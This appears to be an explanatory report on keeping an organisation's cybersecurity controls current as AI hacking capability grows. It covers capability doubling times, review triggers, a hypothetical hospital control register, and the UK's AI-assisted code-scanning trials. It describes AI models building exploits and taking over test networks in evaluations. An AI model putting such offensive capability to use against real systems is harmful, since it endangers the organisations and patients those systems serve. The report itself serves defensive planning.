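In June and July the regulators held nine roundtables with more than 380 organisations. *Insights from the APRA-ASIC Industry Roundtables* (2026) records that participants knew about the threat and thought the industry now had to act on it, but it has no figures on how many firms had changed a control. Some larger firms shared advice and resources with smaller ones, and more advanced firms arranged practical workshops afterwards. Industry associations with more than 70,000 members also took part, so most small firms probably heard about the discussion second-hand or not at all.

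The length of official guidance is another obstacle. According to National Law Review, the US and its allies issued guidance in May with 122 best practices and 18 prerequisites. Their follow-up in June listed five areas for leaders to address: exposed systems, faster patching, old systems, access controls and preparation for incidents. A small firm can read the June guidance in a few minutes, but it still needs someone to turn each area into settings and deadlines.

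Australia's government also told its agencies they did not need the most advanced models to stay protected, as iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reported. ASD gives businesses the same advice and suggests using a harness with widely available models. That suggestion suits a company that writes software, but not a dental practice, which has no code of its own to scan and can't repair its supplier's code even if a model finds a flaw there.

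For such a practice, ASD's April suggestion to move to reputable cloud services is more practical, because the provider then does most of the patching. The practice still has to protect its logins and update its own computers. It could also use CISA's deadlines, which are specific enough to put into a contract with an IT supplier.

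## How can an assessment be kept current?

CISA's three-day deadline suits how fast attackers are in 2026. A dental practice that writes it into a contract with its IT supplier, and doesn't review the contract until renewal, may rely on that deadline long after attackers have become faster. The faster AI capabilities grow and the longer the practice waits between reviews, the more outdated the deadline becomes.

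If a capability doubles every d months and an organisation reviews its controls every T months, the capability grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) between reviews.

| Doubling time (d) | Yearly review | Half-yearly | Quarterly | Monthly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 4.7 months | 5.9 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 4 months | 8.0 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 3.6 months | 10.1 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

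These factors are too low, because the evidence is some weeks old when the reviewers see it, and staff need time to carry out the reviewers' decisions. If the evidence is L months old and the change takes C months, the growth is 2^((T + L + C)/d). Suppose a hospital reviews its controls quarterly, uses test results that are one month old and needs two months to change a setting. With d at 4, the capability grows 2.8-fold before the new setting takes effect, compared with 1.7-fold if only the review interval is counted. Monthly reviews would reduce the growth to twofold. To get much lower, the hospital would also have to make changes faster.

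### Doubling times

The published doubling times refer to a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, explains the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It first estimates how long a skilled person needs for each task, mostly by timing people. It then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time, and finds the task length at which the chance is 50% or 80%.

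The UK's AISI does the same with cybersecurity tasks. In November 2025, it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time at 80% reliability was 4.7 months, and leaving out any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. When AISI published these figures in May, it said that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had far exceeded both trends, and that it could not tell whether a faster trend had begun. The ministers' letter in April had already put the doubling time at four months.

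*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months for tasks that are largely about software. Software skill overlaps with hacking skill but isn't the same, so a hospital could reasonably plan with a doubling time (d) of 4 months and check whether its plans would still work at 3.6.

The growth trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizon of any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every human time is too long by the same factor, so is every model's horizon, and the growth rate stays the same. The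 reanalysis could not rule out an error that grows with task difficulty, for example if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people.

The estimated doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete depends on which tasks are used to measure it. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Doubling times are therefore good enough for deciding how often to review a control, but they can't show whether the control still works.

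### Why longer tasks don't mean proportionally more harm

A model's time horizon measures how difficult a task the model can manage, not how long the model takes. An eightfold increase in the horizon therefore doesn't mean eight times as much damage, and it doesn't directly measure how soon after a patch an attacker has a working exploit.

The test tasks are also less messy than a real intrusion. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's benchmark gives almost no information about AI's wider effects, and quotes METR's list of differences between its tasks and real ones. Software can score every task, no other agents take part, and mistakes rarely carry a penalty. On a defended network, the security team is another agent, and one careless command can end the attack. Witkin's conclusion is too strong for cybersecurity, where an exploit either works or doesn't and an attacker can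 often practise in private. The objection is stronger for the later stages of an attack, which take place on someone else's machines.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* suggests how large the gap can be. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. On METR's tasks, public models were succeeding half the time at lengths of up to 27 hours. OpenAI's tasks depended on existing systems and unwritten knowledge, as an intrusion into an old hospital network does, although they were not attacks. The agents' success rate had doubled since March, so performance on this kind of work is also improving quickly, from a lower level.

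A control can also stay just as effective for a long time while attackers improve, and then fail quickly. A company that patches within 30 days is still ahead of attackers if their typical time to develop an exploit falls fourfold, from 240 days to 60, but it is behind them after another fourfold drop, to 15 days.

Records of real attacks have changed much more slowly than test results. VulnCheck's median time to exploitation fell by a third between 2025 and the first half of 2026. Over the nine months between the midpoints of those periods, a capability that doubles every 4.7 months grows nearly fourfold. Attackers take time to adopt new tools, and many of the flaws in VulnCheck's records are old. A hospital should therefore treat the growth in capability as a reason to check its deadlines, not as a reason to divide them by eight every year.

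### Twenty-one months and eight days

NIST and CISA responded to AI in cybersecurity at very different speeds. NIST published the concept paper for its Cyber AI Profile in February 2025. Megas and colleagues released the preliminary draft on 16 December and took comments until 30 January 2026. NIST held a workshop in January and three working sessions in April and May. In mid-November 2026, 21 months after the concept paper, NIST still listed the project as "Reviewing Comments". A capability that doubles every 4.7 months grows about 22-fold in those 21 months.

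CISA issued BOD 26-04, its directive on patching deadlines, eight days after the executive order of 2 June. According to ExecutiveGov, officials were already considering a three-day limit in May, and the discussions intensified after reports about Mythos Preview. The directive gave agencies 180 days to comply. The quick route took eight months from Anthropic's announcement to the day the deadlines bind, enough time for a little more than threefold growth.

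NIST has good reasons to be slower. CISA can give orders to federal civilian agencies, but use of the Profile is voluntary, so NIST depends on organisations finding it sensible. Consultation also uncovers mistakes while they are still easy to fix, such as the priorities in the draft that lack a reason. CISA took account of feedback from agencies and others, but a longer consultation might have given scanner makers time to prepare for its new criteria.

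Fast updates matter most for numbers that depend on attackers, while principles that many organisations have to share most need consultation, which takes longer. A document that contains both can be updated only as quickly as the consultation allows.

### Three layers

An organisation can avoid this by separating what it wants to achieve from the settings it uses and the tests that support them. For the hospital, the layers might look like this:

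| Layer | Example | Who decides | When it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The hospital closes known flaws before attackers use them | The board | Every few years |
| Parameter | Three days to patch the appointment website | Head of IT | Quarterly, or when a review trigger fires |
| Test | Can an available AI model exploit last month's patches? | Security staff | Monthly, and after major model releases |

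The board approves the outcome once and gives the head of IT authority to change the number of days within limits, for example between one and 14. Without that authority, each change would wait for the next board meeting, which would add weeks to C.

CISA's directive already works partly like this. Its aim is stable, and CISA will reassess the deadlines each fiscal year. Help Net Security reports that CISA will also update, on a rolling basis, the guidance on how to apply them. The facts about a flaw can change on any day, and its deadline can shorten as soon as CISA adds it to the KEV catalogue, without anyone amending the directive. The yearly reassessment is the weak point. If a new model makes three days too long for every exposed system, the table has no shorter deadline, and agencies that want one have to set it themselves.

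NIST could divide the Profile in the same way, keeping the 106 outcomes in the main document and putting suggested numbers in an annex that it reissues every few months. This could provide both the stability and the more specific guidance that participants in its January workshop asked for.

NIST's 2011 guidance on continuous monitoring, SP 800-137, tells organisations to decide how often to check each control. "Continuous" here means often enough to support decisions about risk. The factors to consider include how often the control changes, how much harm a failure would do, known weaknesses and new information about threats. An organisation can therefore treat a jump in AI capability as a reason to check some controls more often, without waiting for new rules. But the guidance leaves the frequencies to the organisation, so one that has always checked a control yearly may keep doing so.

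Incident response shows why it is unwise to wait for new guidance. NIST plans to revise SP 800-61, its main incident response guide, to cover incidents that involve AI. MeriTalk reports that one part may cover security incidents in AI systems, and another may cover misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. NIST may also update its logging guidance. The plan has no deadlines, and the previous revision of SP 800-61 took almost 13 years. Most of the planned work concerns AI systems that go wrong or come under attack. A hospital whose night staff take an hour to decide whether to disconnect a server can start speeding up that decision now.

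### A register for a hospital

The hospital needs a single register that shows staff which assumption each control depends on and what would prompt them to review it. The hypothetical register below describes four controls in early December 2026.

| Control | Assumption | Latest evidence | Owner | Review trigger | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the appointment website within three days | Attackers usually need longer than that | Rapid7's average of three days to exploitation, third quarter of 2026 | Head of IT | A model builds exploits for similar software in under three days | Filter the traffic or take the site offline within six hours |
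| Keep patient records on a separate network | No open path leads there from the office network | The hospital's own test found none, 12 October | Network manager | A model takes over a test network that defeated earlier models, or staff change the firewall rules | Cut the connection; wards use a read-only copy |
| Replace lost security keys after a call back and two questions | A cloned voice and stolen details aren't enough | None of 20 test calls succeeded, 3 September | Help desk manager | A test call succeeds, or another hospital reports a fraud | Hand over keys only in person |
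| Encrypt the laboratory link with P-256 | Breaking the curve takes about 2^128 operations | NSA warning about encryption in use, 2 December | Systems architect | An official warning or a published faster attack | Add a post-quantum method; isolate the link |

Filling in the table shows, for example, that the evidence for the website hardly supports the assumption. If attackers take three days on average to develop an exploit and the exponential model holds, they will have one before the three-day patch deadline 63% of the time. Rapid7 counted only flaws that attackers exploited, so the share for all flaws is lower, but the hospital is clearly relying more on its six-hour fallback than on the deadline.

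The 20 failed test calls are also weak evidence, since a caller with a 14% chance of success on each call would still fail all 20 about one time in 20. The register needs a date for each piece of evidence because people could otherwise easily keep citing those calls for years.

The trigger for reassessing the laboratory link has already been met. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, eight large technology companies joined the US government in urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography. The architect can ask the laboratory whether its software supports a hybrid method without knowing which algorithm is in danger.

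A trigger has to fire early enough to leave time to change the control. If a control fails once models reach some capability level, changing it takes C months, and capability doubles every d months, the trigger should be set at 2^(−C/d) of that level. Suppose the network manager believes the separation will hold until models can complete attacks that take an expert 40 hours, and that rebuilding the network would take six months. If d is 4, the trigger should be set at about 14 hours. A trigger at 40 hours would leave the hospital exposed for the six months of rebuilding.

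### One new model

Suppose a developer announces a model in January 2027 and limits access to selected partners. In the developer's tests, the model builds working exploits for 12 of 20 recently patched flaws in web software, taking five hours on average. It also takes over a monitored test network in 2 of 10 attempts, which earlier models never managed. The announcement does not mention voice cloning or cryptography.

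A security officer compares these results with the register, which takes perhaps an hour. Two triggers fire.

For the website, three days is plainly too long against such an AI model, and the fallback fails too. If the time to an exploit follows an exponential distribution with a mean of five hours, the AI model has a 70% chance of finishing within six hours on a flaw it can exploit, or 42% averaged across all 20 flaws. If the hospital's website provider applied a filter automatically within half an hour, the 42% would fall to about 6%. Attackers can't use the AI model yet, and AISI's estimate of the lag puts an open equivalent at least four months away. The head of IT therefore gives the provider until the end of April to set up automatic filtering. Staff also check what an intruder could reach from the website, because no filter stops everything.

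The result doesn't show that this hospital's network has an open path to the patient records, so the network manager repeats the October test with the best model the hospital can obtain. The test finds that a new backup server connects to both networks, and staff close the path the same week. They keep the rule that records stay on a separate network and update only the date and evidence in the assessment. If the test had found nothing, it would have given only limited reassurance, because the new model is stronger than the one the hospital used.

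The announcement doesn't trigger a review of the help desk's rules, so they stay the same until the next scheduled review. The laboratory link was already under review for a different reason. The announcement has led to a new contract and a repaired firewall, and the other staff didn't have to do anything.

### When a test can no longer raise the alarm

A review trigger works only if the test it relies on can still measure improvement. The longest task in AISI's suite takes an expert 12 hours, so the network manager's 14-hour trigger might never fire, even if the models improved. Mythos Preview completed all six of the suite's longest tasks on every attempt.

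AISI kept the suite usable by limiting each task to 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, success rates were too high to calculate a time horizon. The limit makes models comparable over time but understates what an attacker who uses more tokens could do. A hospital can use the limited test to follow the trend, but should base its worst-case estimate on tests with much higher limits.

A test becomes less precise when models can solve its hardest tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that METR's 12-hour time-horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. By May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Adding harder tasks addresses this problem, and METR had done so by November. The owner of each control should therefore check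 at every scheduled review that the test used for its trigger still contains tasks that the best models fail.

A trigger for reassessment tied to one organisation's tests, or to named releases, will miss some changes in capability, which the scheduled review is meant to catch. METR, for example, needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model and skips some releases. In May, its page listed GPT-5.5 among the models without a measurement. A model can also improve without getting a new name, as Mythos Preview did between April and May.

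Small tests can also set off a trigger by chance. If a trigger fires when a model succeeds in at least five of ten attempts, a model with a true success rate of 45% would set it off about half the time. The owner can ask for more attempts before making an expensive change, and take cheap precautions in the meantime.

### Retesting with AI

Organisations can check their controls more often if AI does part of the work. The UK government tried this in 2026 through a programme called Project Dromos. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes the first phase, in which teams from nine government organisations met weekly for a month and used leading models to search public government code for flaws. They reported 407 findings, and the tokens cost £13,000, or about £32 per finding.

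The teams built their own tools. One team ran each codebase through six AI stages, each challenging the one before. In one case, the system downgraded a finding after establishing that a backup mechanism was in place. Another team ran conventional scanners first, then had models investigate the results and combine them into possible attack paths. A third wrote reusable instructions so that different people could repeat the same audit across hundreds of services. This third approach is the most useful for keeping an assessment current, because results from successive months are comparable only if the method stays the same.

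The most serious flaw the Centre described was in an automated process behind an important digital service. An outsider could have made the process run code of their choice by posting a specially written comment, and might then have obtained secrets that gave wider access. The Centre found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the flaws.

By December, the count had risen to 1,352 flaws in 18 departments. *1.300 de breșe de securitate, identificate cu ajutorul AI, în Marea Britanie* (Moise, 2026) cites parliamentary documents that attribute them to two pilots covering 548 code repositories, or about 2.5 flaws per repository. CNA's *UK says AI trial found more than 1,300 security flaws* reports that departments had fixed all the critical flaws and that the government would spend another £24 million on AI-powered defences.

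The trial shows that AI can find many real weaknesses cheaply, although the token cost excludes the staff who checked the findings and made repairs. It provides less evidence about how well government systems were protected, because some of the 407 findings were already known and covered by other controls, and the first phase examined only published code. To check live servers and their settings, an organisation has to test the running system, as AISI did in its two-week exercise on a copy of its cloud platform.

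Several experts also objected that occasional scans can't keep up with attackers who search around the clock, according to IT之家's *英国政府用 AI 对计算机系统进行安全测试，揪出 1300 多个安全漏洞*. They are right about new code and new settings, which can introduce a flaw the day after a scan. That doesn't mean every department should scan everything all the time, because people still have to deal with the results.

Trail of Bits' *Issues found* shows that most of the security company's AI-assisted bug reports had not led to an accepted fix. The company was using AI to look for bugs in 70 open-source codebases, and by August 2026 it had reported 2,036 potential bugs. It listed 1,357 as confirmed, and project maintainers had accepted fixes for 466, fewer than a quarter of the total. About a third of the reports were unconfirmed, though some of those may be real bugs.

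Suppose the hospital's monthly scan produces 40 findings, each takes two hours to check, and one employee has ten hours a week to check them. The employee can check about 22 a month, so the backlog grows by 18 each month. Weekly scans would make it grow faster. The hospital would do better to scan fewer systems, starting with those that outsiders can reach, or to have software discard weak findings first. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre similarly advises scoping scans carefully and filtering findings before a person reviews them.

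The scanner could also leak information or disrupt systems itself, so NCSC New Zealand advises organisations to limit what such an AI can do and access. For the hospital, that means giving the scanner a copy of the appointment system that contains no patient data, and no permission to change the live system.

AI is better at repeating tests than at inventing them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful. METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, compared with clearly below it a year earlier. For now, people have to write the harder tests that replace saturated ones, and do so more often as models improve.

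### Changing controls too often

Every change to a control costs money, even one that makes the control stronger, because staff have to learn the new rule, suppliers have to adjust their contracts, and some changes break things. Let K be the cost of one change, and suppose the expected monthly loss from an outdated setting rises by g dollars with each month since the last change. Changing the setting every T months then costs K/T + gT/2 a month on average, which is lowest when T = √(2K/g).

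If each change to the control costs the hospital $20,000 and g is $2,500, the best interval is four months, at an average cost of $10,000 a month. Yearly changes would average about $16,700 a month, and monthly changes even more, about $21,300. If automation cut the cost of a change to $5,000, the best interval would fall to two months. The hospital can't know g precisely, and real losses are rare and large, but the formula shows why it should make changes cheaper before making them more often.

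Tight deadlines and frequent changes can do harm that is hard to measure in dollars. Tod Beardsley, formerly of CISA, has warned that overly aggressive deadlines can overwhelm IT teams and weaken their sense of priority. Frequent changes can even help an attacker who calls a help desk. If the rules for replacing a security key change every month, the attacker can claim that they changed again yesterday, and a tired employee may believe it.

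The hospital can reduce needless changes by making it easier to tighten a control than to relax it. One credible test result is enough to shorten a deadline or switch on a fallback. The owner can lengthen the deadline again only at the next scheduled review, with evidence from at least two tests. Some controls will therefore stay stricter than necessary for a few months, so each emergency restriction also needs an end date, when the owner has to renew it or let it lapse.
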